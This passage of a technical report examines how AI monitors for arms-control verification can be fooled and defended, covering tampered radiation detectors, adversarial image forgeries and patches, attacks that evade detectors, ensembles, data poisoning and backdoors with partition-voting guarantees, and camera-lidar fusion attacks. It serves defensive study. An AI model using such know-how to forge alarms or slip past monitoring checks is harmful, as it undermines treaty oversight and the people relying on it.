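Here *pⱼ* and *p′ⱼ* are the counts in energy channel *j* before and after, and *J* is the number of channels (1,024 in this detector). The denominator is the variation expected from chance alone, so an untouched detector should give a value near 1.

The researchers tested two kinds of tampering meant to conceal that a warhead had lost some of its nuclear material. The first duplicated 10 per cent of the counts, but only between 2 and 3 p.m. The inspector's settings included random clock times, so some tests fell within that hour. With an alarm threshold of 2, the altered detector exceeded the threshold in 38 of 100 measurements and the untouched one in none. The second added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value. A detector altered this way exceeded a threshold of 4 in 70 of 100 measurements, while the untouched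 detector produced one false positive, possibly because it had just started up.

Both attacks would cause a miss, but similar code could remove counts from a genuine warhead and make an honest state appear to be withholding material. The test should also work against that attack, because it responds to any change in the detector's behaviour.

Temperature changes can shift this type of detector's readings, which is probably why the researchers needed the higher threshold in one experiment. They repeated the measurements in the same place within a few hours, which inspectors may not be able to do. A more careful attacker could write code that acts only when the detector identifies uranium or plutonium. The test used caesium, so it would not have triggered such code. Inspectors could use standard uranium and plutonium sources instead, but these are harder to handle.

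Inspectors could apply the same idea to a classifier by recording its answers to a secret set of inputs, then running the same inputs again later. This should reveal whether someone had replaced or retrained the model between the two tests. It would probably miss a backdoor that was already present at the first test, because the model would give the same answers both times and random inputs would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

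## Detecting manipulated inputs before an alarm counts

Hashes and repeat tests protect the data and instruments behind a monitor, but they cannot show whether the image that raised an alarm is genuine. Operators can check that image before they accept the alarm. The check can be slow because only flagged inputs need it, about 1,010 out of 100,000 in the earlier example of rare violations.

A check can pass a forged input or reject a genuine one. If the genuine input shows a violation, rejecting it turns a true alarm into a miss.

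### Traces in an image's frequencies

Sandia's check for altered images uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of regular ripples. For one colour channel *X* of *N* × *N* pixels, the strength of each ripple is the magnitude |*F*(*l*, *k*)|, where

*F*(*l*, *k*) = Σ *X*(*m*, *n*) e^(−2πi(*lm* + *kn*)/*N*), summed over all pixels (*m*, *n*).

The numbers *l* and *k* set the ripple's direction and spacing. An attacker's changes can look random from pixel to pixel but still systematically strengthen or weaken certain ripples. Farley and Katinas demonstrated that the check can detect changes made with the Carlini–Wagner method, but their demonstration does not establish how often it does so.

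Other results suggest that the Carlini–Wagner attack is among the hardest to catch. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on the ripple strengths of about 8,000 small photographs and their altered copies, with a separate classifier for each kind of attack. Given one altered and one untouched image, the classifier ranked the altered one as more suspicious 99.7 per cent of the time for the single-step gradient attack and about 98 per cent for repeated-step attacks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack it did so 56.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it leaves less of a trace. Sandia used different pictures, and the check may work better on them.

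*Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a frequency-based detector that was 99 per cent accurate on gradient attacks against small images, but only 50 per cent accurate on Carlini–Wagner and another minimal-change attack against larger photographs. Harder and colleagues got much better results by applying the Fourier transform to the network's internal features instead of the image. An inspectorate could do the same, because it has access to its own model.

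None of these attackers knew about the check. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods against attackers who knew about them, and all ten failed. One detector caught 98 per cent of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker accounted for the detector, every attack succeeded with changes only about 10 per cent larger. On small colour photographs, the increase was less than 5 per cent. These were digital, targeted attacks that made a model mistake one kind of picture for another. None of the ten methods used a Fourier transform, so the result does not directly show that Sandia's check would fail, but the check would need the same test before inspectors relied on it.

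### Objects that do not fit their surroundings

A false object may look out of place even if its pixels give nothing away. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check on this idea for everyday photographs. It works in four steps:

1. An object detector proposes regions of the image that may contain objects.
2. A second network describes how each region relates to the other regions and to the whole scene.
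3. For each type of object, a small network called an auto-encoder learns to compress and rebuild the descriptions that normally go with that type.
4. If the auto-encoder for the reported type rebuilds a region's description badly, the system marks the region as suspicious.

The check ranked a region altered by a digital creation attack as more suspicious than an untouched one about 87 to 89 per cent of the time. For sticker-like patterns the figure was 97 to 99 per cent, although the researchers pasted the stickers into the images digitally. They also tested a check that simplifies the image and looks for a change in the model's answer, but its figure for creation attacks was only 54 to 65 per cent.

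In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) then attacked the context check with full knowledge of how it worked. The table gives their results for creation attacks on two collections of photographs, with the check set to reject 10 per cent of untouched images. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Photographs | Attacker | Detector reports the false object | Of these, share that pass the check | Overall success |
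|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ignores the check | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39% |
| PASCAL VOC | Knows the check | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% |
| MS COCO | Ignores the check | 78.1% | 19.4% | 15% |
| MS COCO | Knows the check | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57% |

Having to get past the check made it harder to fool the detector, but the attack's overall success still rose. Keeping the check's parameters secret gave no protection, because an attack designed on a stand-in copy trained on different images worked equally well. Limiting the attacker to the region of the false object halved overall success to about 33 per cent. A forger on the ground faces at least that limit, because they cannot alter the rest of the scene.

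Context checks also have two weaknesses for treaty monitoring. The auto-encoders need plenty of data, so Li and colleagues had to restrict the MS COCO test to the 11 object types with the most examples, but a monitor has few examples of violations. A real violation may also look out of place, such as a missile launcher in a farmyard, and the check could reject the image that inspectors most need to see.

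### Finding the patch itself

A check can also search for the pattern that fools the model. Adam Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, took ten published patches and pasted them digitally into satellite images at random sizes and positions. He trained a detector to find the patches and tested it on 1,029 other images, where it achieved a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.999. Van Etten concludes in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that such patches are hardly a worry if they are so easy to identify.

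The test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the score does not show how well the detector would find a new patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study, covering 11 defences and 94 types of patch. Its main experiments used patches that hide people from detectors in ordinary photographs. Attackers who knew the defence they faced got past several of the defences, though some held up fairly well.

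Most of the defences also did little against patches that look like natural pictures. One of them, NAPGuard, marked areas that overlapped 77 per cent with one type of conspicuous patch but only 11 per cent with one natural-looking type. Natural-looking patches are weaker attacks, however. Without any defence, three conspicuous types cut the detectors' average precision for people to between 34 and 44 out of 100, while two natural-looking types left it at 71 to 73.

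Retraining on a wider range of patches had uneven results. One defence raised the detectors' precision from 4 to 71 against a type of patch absent from the new training data, while another raised it only from 18 to 22.

PAD, the defence that best withstood informed attackers, takes about 32 seconds per image. Checking only the 1,010 flagged images would take nine hours, compared with 37 days for all 100,000. But in tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them. If it made the same mistake with a real launcher, it would remove the evidence that the alarm was correct.

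An attacker on the ground also has trouble hiding a pattern large and strong enough to work from above. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect physical attacks to need large, colourful patterns. An analyst who zooms in will see the pattern too, and operators can add it to the patch detector's training data while it is still on the ground.

### High scores on familiar images

A more general check sorts images into genuine and manipulated. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, June 2026) compared 20 model designs on three kinds of manipulation in satellite images: AI-generated content, small pixel changes and adversarial patches. Images with small pixel changes were the hardest to tell from authentic ones. The models usually recognised generated content and patches when the test images resembled the training images. But they performed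 poorly on new variants and on images from other sources, so a model with a strong benchmark score was not necessarily reliable for real screening.

In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States measured how large such a drop can be. They trained five detectors to recognise fully AI-generated aerial and satellite images. The first test used the same image generators and sources of genuine images as the training. The second added new generators, and the third changed both the generators and the sources of genuine images.

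| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and sources | Genuine images labelled fake in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |

AIDE wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine images in the first test and 18 per cent in the third. Arndt and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance to differences between sensors and in how providers process images. An inspectorate could therefore cause the same problem without any attacker by buying images from a new satellite.

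Models that locate the altered part of an image also generalise poorly. One model, trained on an older collection, scored 0.951 out of 1 on that collection and 0.266 on the new one. None of these detectors was tested against an attacker trying to evade it.

### What an analyst can see

Having a person look at the flagged image is a good defence against invisible changes. People could not see the changes in Sandia's tests, so an analyst checking an image in which software has falsely detected a cooling tower would see no tower. The analyst should then reject the forged alarm, unless they trust the software more than what they see.

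Human review is weaker when someone has added a realistic object, such as a launcher, to an image, because the analyst sees it too. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026), Arndt, Varshney and colleagues at Oak Ridge report that manipulated satellite images can now pass visual inspection, while fakes in older collections often contain blurring, warped shapes or even website logos. The team produced 30 manipulated images with fewer such flaws, placing most of the added content by hand, but did not test whether analysts could spot them. Analysts would need provenance records or confirmation from a second sensor to expose a good fake.

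Analysts can spot manipulation less easily by eye in radar images, because a reflector's bright point doesn't stand out the way a coloured square does in a photograph.

Tampering is harder still to spot in waveforms, because a seismic trace or radio recording has no ordinary appearance that would make a small change stand out. Software checks may not catch it either. A PNNL report describes a calculated change that an attacker can add to any signal at any moment. The change consists mainly of frequencies already present in the original data, so filters do not remove it. It also withstood common checks that transform a signal and compare the classifier's answers before and after. The tests covered speech recognition and stray radio emissions from electronic devices. They showed that the change can alter how a model classifies a signal, but not that it could create a detection from background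 noise.

For seismic alarms, analysts can still measure the P/S ratio and compare stations, which are better safeguards than looking at the trace.

People can also be fooled without any software. War on the Rocks tells a fictional story about an American tank brigade whose computer vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading its crews to shoot at their own side. The story is based on a real event in which people made the mistake without such a system. Treaty analysts have more time than a tank crew, but a government in a crisis may rush them.

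### When a check rejects a true alarm

Forged alarms are probably much rarer than alarms from unaltered images, which makes a forgery check's rejections unreliable. Suppose a monitor flags 1,010 unaltered images, 10 of which show real violations, and an attacker adds five forged alarms. A check that catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of unaltered images would reject four or five of the forgeries and about 101 unaltered images. Only about 4 per cent of its rejections would be correct, and it would probably discard one of the ten real violations.

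Setting a check to reject fewer genuine images makes its rejections more trustworthy, but it then catches fewer forgeries. In a test by Li and colleagues, a context check caught 93 per cent of altered stop signs when it wrongly rejected 10 per cent of clean regions, and 54 per cent when it wrongly rejected 0.1 per cent. With the second pair of rates, the check in the example would reject about three forgeries and one genuine image. These rates apply only to attackers who do not try to evade the check.

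Each added check discards more true alarms. If three independent checks each reject 10 per cent of genuine images, and a single rejection is enough to cancel an alarm, they will discard 27 per cent of true alarms. A state hiding a real violation could also make a genuine image look manipulated so that it is automatically rejected.

Operators can avoid most of this damage by treating a rejection as a reason to look again. The software would keep the alarm, attach the result of the check and request a new image of the site. This takes analysts' time, which some attackers want to use up.

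### Wearing the analysts down

Sandia has built a prototype digital assistant, INSPECTA, to spare inspectors some tedious tasks, such as checking seals (Evans, 2024, *AI/ML applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*).

Induced false alarms would make the analysts' work more tedious. Suppose the 11 events that Euratom's camera software leaves for close review include one real diversion. If an attacker adds 100 false alarms, the share of real cases falls from 9 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Analysts with the same working hours could give each event only about a tenth of the time. They might also reasonably come to expect every alarm to be false, since nearly all would be. None of the studies described here measured this effect on treaty analysts. An inspectorate could measure it by mixing known test cases into the queue and counting how many the analysts catch.

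Flooding the queue with copies of one pattern would probably not work for long. Van Etten's detector found known patches almost perfectly, so once analysts had identified the pattern, software could group the matching alarms. An attacker would then have to keep creating new versions that also fooled the monitor. Analysts would still need to check a sample of the grouped alarms, in case someone had placed a known pattern beside a real violation.

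## Ensembles of different models

Operators can run several models, called an ensemble, on the same image and raise an alarm only if enough of them agree, instead of checking each alarm after it goes off. The ensemble can take a majority vote, or it can average the probabilities the models assign to each label and choose the label with the highest average.

### What a vote can fix

Voting works very well against ordinary mistakes if the models make them independently. Suppose five models each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent events, and an alarm needs three votes. Among 100,000 innocent events, one model alone would raise about 1,000 false alarms, while the vote would raise about one. If the models always made the same mistakes, the vote would still raise about 1,000.

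An attacker can undo this independence because all five models read the same altered image. The linear calculation used earlier for seismic stations shows roughly how much larger the attacker's change must be to win the vote. If the five models' weight vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the smallest change that fools three of them is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as the change that fools one. If the ensemble averages its scores, the factor is about 2.2. Real models are more alike than this because they all have to recognise the same violations. If each pair of weight vectors met at 60 degrees, fooling three models would take a change only 1.2 times as large as the change that fools one.

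### Why models share weaknesses

Attacks transfer best between models that share an architecture or training data. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this for whole groups of models. It looks for the smallest number *k* of altered copies of an image that together fool a chosen share of *M* models, and divides it by *M*. A low *k*/*M* means that a few altered copies are enough to fool that share of the group.

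Researchers tested three groups of classifiers for handwritten digits. The models in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. The second group also varied the training data and training method, and the third varied the architecture as well. Fooling the third group took markedly more separate attacks than fooling either of the others.

They then further trained 20 varied models on 240,000 digits labelled by a single "teacher" model. Afterwards, far fewer attacks were enough to fool 85 per cent of the group, although each model was individually about as easy to attack as before. Testing the models one by one would have missed the change. In a similar experiment with eight language models, the average number of attacks needed to make all of them give harmful answers fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on text from one model, DeepSeek-R1.

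These attacks were digital, used full knowledge of the models and counted any wrong answer as a success, so they do not show how easily someone could force a chosen false report. Fooling a majority vote is also easier than fooling every model, because the attacker needs only one altered image that fools more than half of them.

The models in a treaty monitor's ensemble are likely to share weaknesses. Several classifiers built on one pretrained network, as in Euratom's camera software, would share most of that network's weaknesses, even if inspectors trained each one differently. If only 20 violations are on record, every model also has to learn what a violation looks like from the same 20 examples.

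### Training models to be different

Engineers can train the members of an ensemble to differ, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and limited the change to about 8 levels out of 255 per pixel.

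| Method | What training encourages | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | Little overlap between the changes that fool each model | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | Different probabilities for the wrong labels | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| TRS | Gradients at right angles, and smoother models | 80.4% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | Different fragile features in each model | 85.4% | 44.3% |
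| CEAT | Extra attention to pictures on which the other models disagree | 85.7% | 51.8% |

Even with CEAT, the researchers' own method, the ensemble mislabelled almost half of the attacked pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the same version was only 27.7 per cent accurate under attack. These figures count any wrong label, rather than a specific one that the attacker chose.

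*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how much models' outputs can change when their inputs change makes each model more robust, but also makes the models more alike, so attacks transfer between them more easily. The training method LOTOS counteracts this by making corresponding layers of different models more orthogonal to each other. It lowered transfer and made ensembles, including those with mixed architectures, more robust to black-box attacks.

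### One attack on all the models at once

An attacker who has copies of all *M* models does not need to attack them separately. The attacker can look for the change *d* that minimises their average loss,

(1/*M*) Σₘ *L*(*fₘ*(*x* + *d*), "violation"),

where *fₘ* is model *m*. Each step then takes *M* gradient calculations instead of one. A majority vote has no useful gradient, because the result jumps when a vote changes, but the attacker can use this average in its place.

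An attacker who has no access to the monitor can also use an ensemble, by calculating attacks on several surrogate models at once. According to *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), these attacks transfer better to unseen models because the combined gradients favour changes that work on many models.

### Reading an image at several sizes

Printed patches often stop working when their size in the image changes, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggested, but did not test, keeping separate models for different image scales and combining their outputs. They expected a patch to fool some of the models but almost never all of them. A hidden object would then be detected at one scale, or the disagreement between models would prompt a person to check the image.

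Their reasoning applies to hiding, which is harder if a detection at any one scale is enough to raise an alarm. That rule also makes forging easier, because a forger gets several chances. With three scales and an independent 5 per cent chance at each, the probability of a false alarm rises to 14 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would lower it to about 0.01 per cent, but hiding would be easier because a real launcher that is clear at only one scale would raise no alarm.

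A well-known defence put several scales into a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed it to work like this:

1. The software makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each and stacks them.
2. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score every label.
3. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these scores so that no single layer can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each label.

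The defence did well against AutoAttack, including a version meant for models that use randomness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it from the published code and designed an attack for it. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 pictures from each collection as they strengthened the attack, with changes to the pictures limited to 8 levels out of 255.

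| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 ordinary gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, calculated on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The noise and CrossMax made the loss so jagged that its gradient no longer pointed towards a successful attack, although such attacks existed. A test of the original evaluation code could have revealed this beforehand. When the researchers modified the classifier so that every image had a successful attack within the allowed perturbation, the code found one only 60 per cent of the time.

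The attackers also made a mistake. Because of a bug, their first report used changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the table shows the corrected results, which again count any wrong label caused by a digital attack from someone who knows the model.

### Guarantees that cover only hiding

Some defences combine several readings of one image in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee, but only against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. It then pools the detections from all the lines. At least one reading will usually leave out the whole patch while keeping the object. In tests on everyday photographs, the guarantee held for 59 per cent of objects when a patch taking up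 1 per cent of the image was far from them, but only 18 per cent when it could lie on top of them.

Pooling the readings does not help against a false object. A reading that leaves out the patch will not contain the object, but all the others might, and one is enough for the software to report it. Requiring the software to still detect the object with the patch covered wouldn't work either, because covering a real launcher also makes it disappear.

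*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) pairs an ordinary detector with a more robust model that only judges whether an object is present. If the robust model finds an object that the detector missed, the system issues an alert. If the detector reports an object and the robust model finds nothing, the system accepts the report, because the robust model misses many real objects. A successful creation attack could produce this second pattern, which the system's guarantee does not cover.

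The alerts also appeared on 0.9 to 4.0 per cent of unaltered images. If a monitor sent them to analysts, that would mean 900 to 4,000 extra flags per 100,000 such images. Instead, counting a report only when both models agree might make forging harder, but the system would then miss real objects that the robust model fails to detect.

### How robust the best classifiers are

Adversarial training on attacked images is still the most dependable defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained this way. The best model on CIFAR-10 was right on 93.6 per cent of ordinary pictures and 75.3 per cent of attacked ones. That is well above the ensembles in the earlier table, though the model is a very large network and the results may not be directly comparable. The best model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories,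 scored 78.8 and 62.1 per cent when attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255.

The field appears to have slowed. In July 2026 the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used models from 2024 or earlier. Eleven of its ImageNet classifiers kept between 39 and 54 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. A simpler attack with 100 gradient steps made the same models look 2 to 6 percentage points more robust, so measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack.

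Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. If a treaty monitor lost as much accuracy on innocent events, it would raise about 8,500 more false flags per 100,000 events, compared with about 1,000 in the earlier example. An ensemble can reduce this loss. On CIFAR-10, the RobustBench model that came closest to the best accuracy on unaltered images combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and was about 4 points below the best.

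### Giving each model its own data

An obvious way to make models differ is to train them on different data. RAND researchers split CIFAR-10 into three parts and trained a separate model on each. Under a black-box attack, these models classified 10 to 12 per cent of images correctly, little better than guessing, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on the whole dataset.

RAND's plan was to use one model at a time and keep the others "on the shelf" to replace it if an attacker stole it, so this was not a test of voting. Even for that purpose the gain was small, because the model trained on all the data still achieved 8 per cent when the attacker had a full copy of it. The researchers recommended the plan only where theft is likely. The result does show that each member of an ensemble becomes weaker when it has less data, so a vote has to make up for that loss before it brings any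 benefit.

### Fifty models and a guarantee against poisoning

Splitting the data is much more useful against poisoning, where it gives a guarantee. The method, from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training record to one of *k* separate parts. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing other records does not move it.
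2. Engineers train one model on each part, with fixed random settings, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. The models vote on each new image, and a fixed rule settles ties.

A record that someone inserts or removes changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. If the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer will stay the same after any

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

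insertions or removals. Here *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models vote 36 to 14 for "no violation". Each changed vote narrows the lead by two, so a poisoner must insert or remove at least 11 records to force a tie. If ties count as "no violation", a false alarm requires at least 12. The records would have to fall into different parts of the training data, and each would have to change its model's answer, so a real attack would probably need more. Altering an existing record can count as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different part, so six altered records might be enough for a tie.

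Analysts could use the same calculation to judge an alarm that has already gone off. If the models voted 45 to 5 for "violation", poisoning could have caused the alarm only if the attacker inserted or removed at least 20 training records. If they voted 28 to 22, three records might have been enough, and the analysts would have good reason to check the training data.

The guarantee holds however the poison is designed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger cannot fool models trained on clean data. But it doesn't protect against adversarial examples, because one altered image could fool all 50 models. The guarantee means only that a limited amount of poison could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

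Using more parts allows a larger guarantee, up to *k*/2 records for *k* parts, but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 70 per cent of pictures with 50 parts, 56 per cent with 250 and 45 per cent with 1,000. With 50 parts, at least half of the test pictures were safe against nine insertions or removals. With 250 parts, this fell to five, because the models were so inaccurate that they often disagreed. On handwritten digits, which are much easier, 1,200 parts still gave 96 per cent accuracy and a guarantee against 448 changes.

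### When there are only twenty violations

The method works poorly on treaty data because violations are so rare. If 20 known violations are spread over 50 parts, at least 30 parts contain none, and a random assignment would leave about 33 without any. A model trained on a part with no violations will always vote "no violation". At most 20 models could vote for an alarm, and a majority takes 26. A few poisoned records could not cause a false alarm, but the monitor would also never report a real violation.

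Operators could lower the number of votes needed for an alarm to, say, 10. A real violation would then have to be flagged by 10 models, most of them trained on a single example of a violation. A poisoner could target the parts of the training data that contain no real violations, where one false record would be the model's only example, and 10 such records might force an alarm.

Using fewer parts avoids empty ones but weakens the guarantee. With five parts and four violations in each, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only two inserted or removed records, fewer than the four false entries in the earlier poisoning example.

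Levine and Feizi's results for German traffic signs suggest how many examples each model needs. The dataset has 43 types of sign and an average of about 900 pictures of each. With the data split into 50 parts, each model had about 18 pictures of each type, and the vote was 89 per cent accurate. With 100 parts and about nine pictures of each type, accuracy fell to 56 per cent.

A variant that splits only the labels does much better. All the models use features learned from the whole collection without its labels, and each is then trained on the labels for its own part. With 400 parts, which left each model two or three labelled pictures of each type, the vote on traffic signs was 96 per cent accurate, and at least half of the test pictures were safe against 176 flipped labels. If this carried over to treaty data, 20 violations could supply ten models with two each, and a unanimous "no violation"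 would survive up to five flipped labels. It is doubtful that the result would carry over, because features learned from a collection with one violation in thousands of events may not capture what makes a violation distinctive. The guarantee also covers only false labels, not poisoned examples with correct labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines partition voting by cutting the data into smaller parts and giving each part to several models in an overlapping pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models need as few examples as possible to learn. A treaty body with 20 examples of violations would then gain more from models that need fewer examples than from a better way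 of counting their votes.

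## Combining different kinds of sensor

Sensor fusion combines evidence from different kinds of sensor, such as cameras, radar, seismometers and radio receivers. An altered photograph can fool every model that reads it, but it does not change what the other sensors record of the same event. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommended sensor fusion because a patch printed to mislead a camera has no effect on a radar or on a program that analyses radio traffic. An attacker who cannot break into the computers would have to trick three kinds of sensor at once. The RAND team did not test this, but they cite a study of ensembles and an interview with an expert at DARPA, the US military's research agency, in support.

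### Three voting rules

Suppose a treaty monitor has three independent sensors. Each wrongly raises an alarm for 1 per cent of innocent events (*f* = 0.01) and detects 90 per cent of violations. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real network. The false-alarm rate of the whole monitor depends on how many sensors must agree:

- any one sensor: 1 − (1 − *f*)³
- two of three: 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³
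- all three: *f*³

Replacing *f* with 0.9 gives the share of violations detected. The last two columns of the table cover an attacker who fully controls one sensor's report and uses it to force an alarm or prevent one.

| Sensors needed for an alarm | False alarms | Violations detected | False alarms if the attacker forces one sensor's alarm | Violations detected if the attacker blocks one sensor's alarm |
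|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% | 2.0% | 81.0% |
| All three | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 72.9% | 0.01% | 0% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree protects best against forged alarms but worst against concealment. If each sensor independently gives a false report 1 per cent of the time, a forger who controls one sensor succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, but a state that can block one sensor will never trigger an alarm. Requiring two of three is a compromise, though a forger who controls one sensor still raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.03 to 2.0 per cent. If the forger repeats the false report on 30 occasions and the other two sensors make independent errors each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent.

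A vote also discards useful information, because analysts who see only "alarm" cannot tell whether two sensors or all three raised it. Among 100,000 events with 10 violations, the two-of-three rule would raise about 40 alarms, and about 10 of them would be correct. When all three sensors raise the alarm, it is correct about 99 per cent of the time. When exactly two do, it is correct about 8 per cent of the time, because a good third sensor would probably have detected a real violation.

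They could instead weigh each report by how much more likely it is during a violation than during an innocent event. For an alarm from one of these sensors, that ratio is 90 (0.9/0.01). If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone would force the alarm during an innocent event, the ratio drops to about 15. Eliminating the sensor's ordinary false alarms would raise it only to 18, so beyond a certain point better protection against tampering helps more than better accuracy.

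### When sensors fail together

The figures above hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that triggers all three sensors at once. The false-alarm rate when all three must agree then rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. The two-of-three rate rises from 0.03 to 0.12 per cent. The any-one rate falls slightly, to 2.8 per cent, because more of the errors coincide.

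Shared training data is one such cause. A reference dataset might hold a satellite image, a seismic record and a radio recording for each known violation. Someone who added one invented event to it would corrupt the training data for all three sensors' classifiers. Developers also use one sensor's data to label another's. Some of the programs in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimate distances from a camera and a radar, and developers train such programs with laser measurements as the correct answers. An error in the laser data would therefore affect how the program uses both other sensors.

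Another cause is a cue, a report from one sensor that makes operators point another at the same place. Cues can help against hiding, as the RAND team noted for radar reflectors, but a forger can also exploit them. Suppose operators lower the optical classifier's threshold at places the radar has flagged, which raises its false-alarm rate there from 1 to 10 per cent. A forger who controls the radar report would then get both sensors to raise an alarm in one attempt in ten, instead of one in 100. Operators can avoid this by keeping the ordinary threshold and having someone judge the photograph without knowing what the radar showed. They would also need to record visits that found nothing, because otherwise the file on a site would contain only the evidence against it.

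The software that combines sensor data can fail too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes attacks on the fusion steps that align the data, convert positions from one sensor's view to another's, and make the decision. One digital attack in the survey, DejaVu, misaligns the data in time. A treaty monitor also has to match records by place and time, so someone who could change only the recorded times might make it pair a genuine tremor with a genuine picture of unrelated digging. The digital signatures on test-ban data protect each station's records, but not the matching software.

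Finally, a single physical act can affect several sensors. A chemical explosion shakes both the ground and the air, so seismic and infrasound stations would each detect an explosion, but the matching detections would not show whether it was nuclear. A metal decoy shaped like a vehicle could resemble a real one in both optical and radar images.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. In one study, optimised physical objects simultaneously misled a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light. The review classes this as a hiding attack, so the study does not show that one object could make all three sensors report something that isn't there.

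### Attacks on cars that combine a camera and a laser

The main evidence on how fused systems behave under attack also comes from cars. Khan and colleagues list only seven of the 48 studies as attacking fusion. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

The simplest kind of fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and checks whether the results match. The software projects the laser detector's three-dimensional box, *b_L*, onto the camera image and accepts a match if

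IoU(Proj(*b_L*), *b_C*) > *τ*.

Here *b_C* is the camera detector's box, and IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The check has a gap, because a single camera does not measure distance. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears in the image at

*u* = *FX*/*Z*,

where *F* depends on the lens. Doubling both *X* and *Z* leaves *u* unchanged. A false object can therefore match a real car in the image while lying far in front of it or behind it.

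*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this gap to make the system detect objects that aren't there. The attacker fires laser pulses that add up to 200 false points to each scan, but cannot tamper with the camera. Adding the points without regard to the camera image generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the four fusion programs. The fourth was easier to fool, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

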